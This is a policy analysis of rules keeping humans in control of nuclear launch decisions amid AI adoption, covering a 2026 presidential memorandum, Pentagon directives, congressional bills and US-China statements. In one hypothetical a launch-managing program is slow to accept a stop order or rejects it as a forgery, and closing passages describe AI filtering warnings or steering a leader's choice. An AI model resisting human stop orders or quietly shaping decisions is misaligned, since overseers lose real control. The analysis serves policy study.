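Trump's memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the adoption of AI. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" on that adoption, and he ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give national security staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons.

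Section 3(f) of the 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum, "and associated guidance", but the 2026 memorandum doesn't list the guidance it repeals. In its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House describes the repealed text as "the Biden Administration's NSM-25" and criticizes it for burdening agencies with "ideological mandates". Unless an official confirms that the repeal covers the framework, the end of the framework's nuclear clause remains an inference from the words "and associated guidance".

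The inference is strong, though. NSM-25 ordered officials to write the framework, the framework had no other source of authority, and few documents could better fit the phrase "associated guidance". Section 3(c) of the new memorandum also calls for a fresh policy on governing AI in national security systems, which was the framework's subject. The privacy group EPIC read the change broadly too, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, though its concern was civil liberties, and it complained mainly that agencies now had little guidance on protecting them.

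An agency may still follow the old framework as good practice, but it can also choose to stop. If the 2026 repeal ended the nuclear ban, the ban lasted a little over nineteen months.

Nothing suggests that officials repealed the nuclear clause on purpose. Weeks earlier, the administration had promised in its treaty report to keep a human in the loop. More likely, the clause was lost because it was in a document that the White House disliked for other reasons. The repeal has the same legal effect either way.

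Some of the new text might partly replace the old clause. The memorandum repeatedly protects the "chain of command", which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. Software is not an individual, so a general could reasonably refuse to let a program hold a place in that chain. But the definition covers only those who exercise authority, so using a classifier that filters warnings but commands nobody would not violate it.

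AI systems must also be "controllable", which under the memorandum means that someone can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is weaker than the one it replaced. It describes a person on the loop, and it works badly for ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

Another provision requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that objected to its model being used in nuclear command could refuse to sell it, but under this rule it could not keep a way to stop the model later.

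Three further guidance documents were due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: an update of Directive 3000.09, the governance policy under section 3(c), and a classified annex for "sensitive national security issues". It is unclear whether officials met the deadline for the directive or the policy. The annex could exist without any public sign. If the administration kept a specific rule on AI and nuclear launch, it would probably be in the annex, though that is a guess. A secret rule would not reassure China or Russia.

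### What the Pentagon's own rules still require

The memorandum refers to the Secretary of War because Trump gave the Department of Defense a second name in September 2025. The department's legal name and the Secretary's power over its directives have not changed.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers only part of the nuclear chain. It deals with weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and it requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. An ICBM that flies to a target chosen by planners is not autonomous in this sense. The directive would matter for software that moved the aim points of nuclear weapons by itself, but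 it has little bearing on a warning classifier, an automatic relay or a language model that drafts strike options.

The Pentagon's rules on nuclear "surety", its term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, are broader. Directive 3150.02 sets the basic standards. It requires the military to have positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, stop anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper orders, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons physically secure. More detailed rules under these standards include the two-person rule, coded locks, crew launch procedures, and certification of the people and software involved.

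These rules are decades older than NSM-25 and don't derive from it, so it makes no sense to call them its "associated guidance". The two-person rule and the launch procedures would be obstacles to replacing a missile crew with a program today, regardless of what Trump or Biden wrote about AI.

However, the requirements for human involvement come more from the detailed rules than from the basic standards. A machine that launched only on a genuine presidential order might satisfy the standard against unauthorized launch, and the department could then change the crew procedures to allow it. The rules also focus on the weapons, so they protect against a launch that no President ordered, but much less against one that a President orders because software gave him misleading information.

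The June memorandum also gives the Secretary a reason to reopen them, because section 3(e) requires him to bring "all relevant policies and guidance" into line with the new policy and then review them every year. He could call a slow certification process an unnecessary barrier, or he could cite the memorandum's demand for "rigorous" testing and leave the process alone. The text supports either choice, so the outcome would depend on who held the job.

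That leaves the 2022 posture review, which an administration can replace by publishing another or can stop quoting. Trump's memorandum did not change the 2022 review. The Pentagon may no longer treat the document as current, but it more likely still holds to the sentence on keeping a human in the loop. The May 2026 treaty report kept the substance of that sentence, and STRATCOM's commanders have spoken in similar terms. The report came out about a month before the memorandum, so it can't show what officials concluded afterwards, but nothing in the memorandum contradicts it.

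### Four drafts of a ban

Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to write a prohibition into law, using different verbs each time, and the choice of verb determines which machines the ban would cover.

The first attempt was the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), sponsored by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four. It would have barred using any federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that is "not subject to meaningful human control". The bill defined that control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. It adopted the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Directive 3000.09 as it stood on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could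 not have escaped the law by later editing the directive. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

On 17 March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, the Department of Defense could not use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Secretary could waive the bill's ban on autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban. Slotkin's office argued in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that the launch decision should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". However, the ban covers only executing a launch, so it would not stop a machine from making the decision if a human crew carried it out.

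Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, is the broadest of the four. It would forbid the department to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to execute its launch or detonation. Another section, however, lists exactly the same uses as "high-consequence" applications, which a senior official may approve after testing and legal review, with notice to Congress. The ban should prevail over this conflicting section, which adds conditions and contains no language lifting any prohibition, but a determined Pentagon lawyer could use the overlap to argue otherwise.

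Gillibrand's bill does more than the others to equip the person in the loop. For each approved high-consequence application, an accountable person would need training in how it fails, access to the information behind its outputs as far as technically possible, and the "authority and practical ability" to override it. The bill's definitions mention any use of AI relating to NC3, so the Secretary could apply these conditions to warning software.

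The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the fourth version into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it finished on 10 June. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed that the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text. Their bill would prohibit the Secretary from using "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The committee's wording, as Liang quotes it, adds detonation. The Coons–Reed bill exempts some systems, such as mines and certain defensive weapons, from its general rules on testing and human judgment, but not from the nuclear ban, which only another statute could override.

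The next table applies each of the four nuclear clauses separately to machines like those discussed in the previous section. The verdicts are interpretations.

| Would the ban apply if ... | a clock launches when no one answers? | AI launches on the President's order, with no crew? | AI changes the targets? | AI deletes warnings unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, unless a human controls the choice | No |
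| Slotkin | Only if the clock relies on AI | Yes | No | No |
| Gillibrand | Only if the clock relies on AI | Yes | Yes | No, but senior approval might be necessary |
| Senate committee | Yes, on most readings | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The first cell is surprising because the 2023 sponsors clearly meant to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war. But the definition they borrowed requires an autonomous weapon to select its own targets, and a clock that fires a fixed war plan selects none. The clock does take control of the timing away from people, which the sponsors counted as a loss of meaningful human control, but a court would reach that question only after deciding that the clock was an autonomous weapon.

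The Senate committee's draft deals with the clock best because it covers "autonomy" as well as AI. Its weakness is that a President could switch the clock on in advance and then claim that he had made the decision himself. Johnson's predecessors could have made the same claim about the Furtherance orders.

The committee's draft is weaker than Slotkin's and Gillibrand's on how a launch is carried out. Once the President has chosen to launch, the words "decision to initiate" do not obviously prevent software from doing everything that launch crews do now. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the measure "essentially bans" AI from launching nuclear weapons, but this overstates the draft, which bans AI from deciding to launch them.

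Using AI "for" a decision probably does not include using it to inform the decision. On that wider reading, the draft would cover the warning classifier and even a language model that summarized intelligence for the President. But the Coons–Reed bill makes it department policy to "maximize uses" of AI, and the committee kept those words. Legislators who wanted to keep AI out of every briefing on nuclear use would not have started with that policy.

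Slotkin's bill and the committee's draft also limit autonomous weapons' use of lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment. Those limits might stop software from picking new nuclear targets, depending on what counts as appropriate.

None of the four nuclear clauses covers human involvement in informing the President or in ending nuclear use, both of which were part of the framework's rule. Even the strictest draft would be narrower than the framework in those respects, though it would have the force of law. Gillibrand, Coons and Reed also dropped the framework's "intent or purpose" condition.

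### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills have little chance of passing alone. Their provisions are more likely to pass as part of the NDAA, which has had a difficult 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the votes. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 to 9 and reported it on 15 June as S. 4784. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed to limit debate. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 to 212.

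Committee staff began to reconcile the two texts in September without waiting for a Senate vote. As of mid-November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were about to meet to settle the open questions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The firm thought enactment likely but expected no floor votes before December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, told reporters the act and the defense spending bill would be resolved together. That ties the nuclear clause to an unrelated dispute over money.

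Holland & Knight lists disputes over the level of spending, the conflict with Iran, the right to repair equipment, foreign shipyards and the department's name, but none over AI in nuclear launch. That is mildly encouraging for the clause, since negotiators tend to cut disputed provisions, but it also means that few people would notice if the clause were dropped.

Trump could still veto the result. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 act and Congress overrode him, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has said he is unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. If the act does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, both texts lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and because they wrote nearly all of the 2026 proposals, a nuclear clause would probably return in some form.

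Passing the clause would also leave open who checks compliance. The committee would have the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation make sure that AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

### Whether Congress may limit the President here

Any of these bans would face a constitutional objection. Article II makes the President Commander in Chief, and people who read that clause broadly argue that Congress may decide what forces exist but not how he directs them in war. Chief Justice Salmon Chase drew the same line in his separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), writing that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

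Deciding how to transmit an order, and whom or what to trust to carry it out, looks very much like command. A President who feared that a surprise attack would kill him and his successors within minutes might want a system that guaranteed retaliation. Eisenhower approved advance instructions for a similar emergency on his own authority as Commander in Chief. On this view, a statute that forbids one way of retaliating takes a military option from the one person to whom the Constitution entrusts it, when he would need it most.

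The reply rests on Article I, which empowers Congress to raise armies, control spending and make "Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". A ban on a type of launch equipment easily fits that description. Congress already sets the minimum number of ICBMs the Air Force must deploy, and it has long regulated the forces' training, discipline and equipment.

The bans would also leave the President free to launch any weapon, at any time, at any target, or to refuse. He would lose only the power to let a machine make that choice for him, and Slotkin's office presents this limit as a protection of his authority. Someone who believes that the Constitution gives this decision to the President alone has a reason to object if he delegates it to software.

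Older cases support this side. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential instructions that exceeded what an act of Congress allowed. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. A President can still sometimes prevail over a statute, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), but that case concerned the recognition of foreign governments, not the armed forces.

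On balance the reply is stronger, but how strong depends on the wording. A bar on spending money to build an automatic launch system, applied in peacetime, is the easiest to defend because it concerns what equipment the forces have. A rule against "using" such a system is harder to defend if a President orders its use during a war. Gillibrand's clause on targets is probably the hardest to defend, since choosing targets is close to what Chase meant by the conduct of campaigns. She could answer that her clause restricts the planners' tools and leaves the President free to strike any target.

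Courts are unlikely to settle this dispute, which would arise years before any missile attack, when Pentagon lawyers decide whether engineers may build or certify a system. A statute would matter a great deal then, because the lawyers would have to advise the Secretary that the project was illegal unless the President's constitutional theory was right. Trump could sign the act and attach a statement that he will interpret the ban in line with his powers as Commander in Chief, as Presidents of both parties have done with other defense provisions. The ban would remain law, but the department's lawyers would know how the President expected them to read it.

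## What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, and what has followed

A US statute would constrain only American officials. China's only joint commitment with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons is a sentence from the Lima meeting of 16 November 2024. It covers less than the American formula, and nobody signed it. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump's Treasury Secretary described a broader agreement on military AI, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention one.

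### Before Lima

The United States, Britain and France wrote their joint 2022 paper, which promised human control and involvement, for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and China, the other two nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, did not join the paper.

The United States then sought a commitment from a wider group of countries through its 2023 declaration on military AI, but it removed the promise of human control over nuclear weapons decisions before the launch because allies wanted more discussion. China's objections do not seem to have played a part, and China did not join the declaration. The removal weakened the American position, since the United States was about to press China for the same promise.

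Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a program by Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, lists the risks and global governance of AI among the topics. The talks probably did not cover nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, which carries Reuters reporting. Earlier in May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the three-power promise.

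The next attempt came in September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul. About sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action." Its sentence on nuclear weapons closely followed the three-power paper. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document.

At a press briefing in Lima two months later, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, about this. The reporter described the Seoul document as a deal "that said no AI use in nuclear launches". That overstates the blueprint, which calls for human control and involvement but doesn't bar AI from launch systems. In the White House transcript, Sullivan neither confirmed nor denied that China had refused to sign, and said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. Asked whether Beijing's position had moved, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had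 this agreement today."

### Two accounts of one meeting

The White House and the Chinese government issued separate accounts of the Lima meeting. China's account is available in English as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), which the Foreign Ministry published, and in Chinese in a report by 韩 and 杨 for the state news agency Xinhua.

| | White House | Chinese ministry, in English | Xinhua, in Chinese |
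|---|---|---|---|
| The nuclear wording | Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical, except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 ("should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons") |
| Its position | A separate sentence, after one on AI safety | A separate sentence, after one on AI cooperation | The last clause of a sentence on AI governance |
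| Military AI in general | Both leaders stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Nothing |

The two English versions of the nuclear sentence share thirteen consecutive words. The accounts otherwise differ a great deal, for example on Taiwan and cyberattacks, so officials almost certainly agreed on the sentence in advance.

The grammar of the Chinese sentence also allows the reading "uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons". This would be a broader commitment, because human control could continue after the decision to use the weapons, through the launch. The ministry's translation supports the narrower meaning, and Chinese officials do not seem to have argued for the broader one.

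Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. Read literally, the commitment would rule out a simple clock that launched missiles by itself as well as a machine-learning program that did so. But both governments placed the sentence in a passage on AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reported it as a call for "human control, instead of AI". An official who wanted to exempt older automation could point to that context, but the wording gives anyone who objected a better argument.

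The sentence on military AI in general in the American version is missing from both Chinese versions of 2024. Beijing may not have agreed to it, or may only have chosen not to publish it. CCTV's program of October 2026 supports the second explanation, since it reports that both presidents affirmed in Lima that they would develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV is not the Foreign Ministry, but a state broadcaster would be unlikely to credit Xi with a promise his government had rejected.

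Sullivan called it "the first time the U.S. and the PRC has made this statement". KIOS's NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes it as the first time China had done so. The second description is more useful because the United States had published its own promise in 2022, and the news in Lima was that China had accepted one.

### What each government may still do

The American formula requires human involvement in actions that inform or carry out a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, so a great deal of automation could comply with it but not with the American formula.

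Either government could let software discard satellite warnings before an officer saw them, estimate how likely an attack was, and write and rank the options for its leader, who would still decide. CCTV's program describes a similar case that did not involve a decision about nuclear weapons. Citing a CNN report of September 2026, it says that American forces prepared to stop and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer looked again just before the operation and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the officer had not looked again, people would have decided to board the ship because of a chatbot's error. A nuclear decision made that way would satisfy the Lima sentence on its ordinary reading.

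Either government could also automate everything after the order. Software could check the leader's identity, send the message, unlock the warheads and launch the missiles with no crew present. That would remove the officers who can now question a doubtful order or refuse to turn a key. The three-power paper and the Seoul blueprint both covered these steps with the word "executing".

The Lima sentence also doesn't cover ending a nuclear war. For example, a leader might approve the first in a series of strikes that a program manages over several hours, then want to stop before the last. The Lima wording would not rule out a program that was slow to accept that order or rejected it as a forgery. It would be reasonable to argue that each strike is a new decision to use nuclear weapons and so needs a human each time, but a government could reply that the whole plan was one decision.

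The statement does not specify which human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably convenient for both sides, since the American President has sole authority to order a launch, while China's nuclear forces are under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. But a leader could also delegate the decision to a general, or to a much more junior officer, without breaking the commitment.

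The statement is hardest to apply to a decision made in advance. A leader might switch on a system that launches missiles if enemy warheads destroy the capital and nobody answers a signal. He could say he controlled the decision because he chose the conditions for launch. The opposing argument is that "maintain" requires human control to still exist when the weapons are used, and a dead leader cannot change his mind if the signal failed for some ordinary reason. That argument is stronger, but the statement's wording doesn't settle the matter.

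On the other hand, "control" may require more at the moment of decision than "in the loop" does. If control means that the person understands the situation and could realistically choose otherwise, a leader with two minutes and a single machine-written recommendation might not have it. On this reading, the Lima sentence would also cover the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding, because bad information can destroy control. Neither government has endorsed this reading, but it is the main reason not to treat the sentence as just a shorter version of the American one.

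### What a pair of readouts amounts to

Biden and Xi signed nothing, and their governments did not issue a joint statement, but a commitment can still be binding under international law without either. In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* case (1978), the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué by two leaders could be a binding agreement, though it found that the Greek and Turkish communiqué did not commit either country to come before the court. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), it held France to public statements by its president and ministers that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it found that France had intended to be bound by them.

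The Lima wording shows little sign of an intention to be legally bound. France had announced what it would do, whereas Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" for human control, which is closer to a shared opinion, and the Chinese text has "should". Sullivan described the sentence as one of the "basic principles" to build on. It is very unlikely that either government thought it was accepting a legal duty, and neither could realistically take the other to court over it.

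The two governments issued separate readouts, so there is no single authoritative text and each can quote its own version. The readouts contain no definitions, end date or procedure for complaints. A later government could stop repeating the statement without formally withdrawing from anything, leaving others unsure whether it still applied.

This also made the statement hard to repeal. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's instructions to American agencies, but it did not affect the statement, because a diplomatic readout is not an instruction to an agency. For the same reason, no American agency has ever been ordered to carry out the Lima sentence. In practice the 2024 framework served that purpose, and Trump has probably rescinded it. US policy still conforms to the sentence because of older Pentagon rules on launch crews and, above all, because no President has wanted to give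 up the decision.

Reporters asked Sullivan in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement. "No, obviously not," he replied.

### Why Beijing accepted, and what people thought it was worth

Chinese officials have offered little public explanation of the statement. The Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, and Sullivan told reporters to ask Beijing. The closest thing to a reason in the Chinese account is Xi's general remark that the two countries have to cooperate on global challenges, including AI, and that major countries should shoulder their responsibilities.

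Differences in wording and setting may also help explain why China accepted a shorter sentence in Lima after declining to endorse a longer one in Seoul. The Lima sentence left out the words "informing and executing", which would have invited questions about how China's warning systems and launch units work. In Seoul, China would also have been joining a document that the United States and many of its allies supported, while in Lima Xi and Biden spoke as equals.

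The sentence also contained no commitment from China on the number of its weapons. Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to nuclear arms talks, and official discussions that briefly resumed in November 2023 had stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States, and China has never formally described its arsenal. Sullivan distinguished the Lima statement from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He described the statement as part of "nuclear risk reduction", the effort to avoid mistakes and miscalculation.

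China's stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. At least on paper, a country that plans only to retaliate has less reason to let a machine make the decision than one that plans to strike quickly. In semi-official meetings with American scholars and retired officials that year, Chinese academics said their country's nuclear policy had not changed and called Western assessments of its buildup exaggerated. If Chinese leaders also saw the policy as unchanged, promising to "maintain" human control would not have required them to change anything.

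Americans valued the statement differently depending on what they expected from it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) called it "a big victory" for Biden after months of reported resistance. Sullivan claimed less for it. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. By that reasoning, even an obvious statement is useful if it is the first one the two governments have made together.

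The argument is reasonable, but it means the statement's value depends on what came next. Sullivan hoped for further steps, while Reuters wrote that it was unclear whether any would follow. Two years later, there is no public sign that American and Chinese officials have held talks specifically on AI in nuclear command.

### The UN vote and the summits of 2026

Both Lima accounts mention that the United States and China had co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI that year. Those resolutions covered non-military AI, so they did not commit either country to anything on weapons.

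In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by a large majority. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China appears to have abstained. These votes don't contradict the Lima statement, because the resolution went further. It called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI, and for nuclear-armed states to publish their policies on this. A government could accept that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons and still refuse to let the Assembly tell it how to run its command systems. The votes suggest that Lima marked the limit of what Washington and Beijing would accept in public, at least for the time being.

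Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to CCTV, in effect restarting the talks Biden and Xi had begun in Geneva. They met again in Washington on 24 September and described their aims differently. In a post before the meeting, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi then called for AI development to be "always under human control".

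That phrase resembles the Lima sentence, which applied human control only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Washington, Xi applied it to the development of an entire technology. The broader use sounds more ambitious, but it is harder to say what would violate it.

The Washington summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, had called the dialogue the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" that week, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House was calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November. CCTV reports that on 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". American officials now use "super intelligence",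 or SI, for AI in general, while most specialists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

The channel's status is also uncertain. CCTV quotes Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood that it was already working. In a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. He expected them to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Public descriptions of the dialogue do not mention nuclear weapons, and the Treasury's leading role suggests that nuclear forces were not its main subject.

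### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on the military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries Reuters' account of the interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

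- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first rule covers every military decision in which AI plays the deciding role, including small ones. The second allows autonomy in any action that is not "major". The third covers only an operation's launch, so AI could run the rest. It also requires a human whether or not the alternative is AI.

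The Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. Xinhua's full Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), attributes one sentence on the subject to Xi, who said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report does not list this among the points on which both sides agreed, which include an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" but nothing on military AI. According to the report, Trump named super intelligence as an area for closer cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives Xi's sentence in the same terms.

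Trump's account was closer to Xinhua's than to Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to set at least some minimum limits on super intelligence. Asked what the minimum meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (张, 2026, *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*). *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, adds that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. He did not mention a rule about military action in either remark, as these outlets report them.

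VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi and Trump may have agreed on the rule orally and left it out of the official accounts, perhaps because their officials had not settled the wording. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control, and Trump's assent to it, into something more specific than either man said. The second explanation fits the published evidence somewhat better, since it accounts for both Trump's vagueness and the omission from the Chinese text. But Bessent had helped set up the dialogue, travelled with Trump and repeated the claim in several forms, so it would be rash to conclude that he invented it.

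After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence within a day, so evidence of the agreement did not depend on one official's memory.

The table shows how the Lima sentence and Bessent's account would apply to some possible systems, assuming his account is accurate. The verdicts are based only on the wording, because neither government has explained how it would apply that wording.

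| System | Lima sentence | Shenzhen, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| AI launches nuclear weapons on its own reading of the warning data | Barred | Barred |
| AI filters the warnings that reach a leader | Allowed | Allowed on most readings |
| Software launches the missiles without crews after a leader's order | Allowed | Allowed, because the leader was involved |
| A simple timer launches if nobody answers | Barred, unless advance approval counts as control | Barred by his third version, unless advance approval counts as involvement |
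| AI starts a large conventional attack | Not covered | Barred |
| AI chooses targets in an attack that a commander has ordered | Allowed for nuclear attacks, otherwise not covered | Barred only by his first version |

The Shenzhen understanding is broader in subject than the Lima sentence. It would cover a conventional missile attack on an enemy's command centers or radars, which the Lima sentence doesn't address. Such an attack could start a nuclear war even if no machine had any part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. For anyone worried about escalation, this wider scope is the most valuable part of what Bessent described.

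Bessent's wording requires less of the human, because he spoke of involvement where the leaders in Lima spoke of control. An officer who starts a program or watches it run is involved, but may not control what it decides. "Involved" could become the usual standard because it is more recent and covers more weapons, although Chinese and American officials had accepted "control" for nuclear decisions.

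It is also unclear what "major" means. A full-scale missile attack or any nuclear strike must count as major. But a program or military unit might classify a cyberattack that disabled another country's warning satellites as minor, while the country that lost them in a crisis would see it very differently. Ordering missile launchers out of their garrisons harms nobody but could persuade an opponent that an attack was coming. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments would also have to decide how much human participation is enough. Trump said that they had not discussed definitions at all.

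The American use of "SI", for "super intelligence", adds to the confusion, since Beijing still uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. If Bessent meant AI in general, the rule covers even a simple program that sorts radar signals. A Chinese officer who took "super intelligence" literally might think the rule covered only systems that do not yet exist. Translators of a signed text would have to choose a term, and someone would notice the discrepancy.

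Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing definitions matter because China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The same argument applies to American forces.

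Neither government has disowned the 2024 Lima sentence, and Shenzhen did not replace it. In October 2026, CCTV cited it as part of the two countries' record on AI, and the Trump administration's treaty report of May 2026 repeated the stricter American promise. A nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, so the two commitments overlap without conflicting. A government that followed the Lima sentence would usually also follow Bessent's rule for nuclear weapons.

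The greater risk is that officials will begin to cite the Shenzhen understanding instead of the Lima sentence. The Lima sentence is limited, but both governments published it in nearly the same words, and it covers the most important decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding rests on one American official's interview. If American officials present it as the current agreement while Chinese officials keep quoting Xi's phrase about AI in general, each side could be citing a commitment that the other has never published.

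Trump told Reuters after Shenzhen that he liked the idea of a joint agreement to limit nuclear weapons but thought it would be very hard to negotiate, according to 张. A written statement on who decides to use the weapons would be much easier to agree on, since both governments have published one before. In November, Reuters expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

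## How AI can shape a decision that a human still makes

A President could comply with both the Lima sentence and the rule Bessent described after Shenzhen and still do little more than approve a machine's conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives an extreme example. An automated system processes all the satellite and radar data without human involvement and sends the national leader a recommendation marked as high confidence. The leader makes the decision, but everything he knows about the attack comes from the system, so he cannot judge whether the recommendation is right. The American wording would probably rule this out, but the Lima sentence, on its ordinary reading, would not.

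The leader in this example has nominal control because nothing happens without his approval. He would have effective control only if his own judgment could also change the result. If nearly all sensible people in his place would make the same choice given the same recommendation, but changing a setting in the software would reverse his choice, then whoever chose the setting had more control over the outcome than he did.

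A President keeps effective control of a decision if he has an independent second source of information and enough time to consult it. Leaders have always depended on what other people tell them, and a general's hunch can be as hard to explain as a machine's output. But a President can ask the general how he knows, and can ask another adviser who may disagree.

AI could weaken human control by determining what the President sees, leaving him less time to think, or giving him a wrong idea of what the machine has taken into account.

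### What the President is shown

A hypothetical warning system might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days, or about once every three years. The probability of an attack after an alert depends partly on its probability beforehand, which statisticians call the prior.

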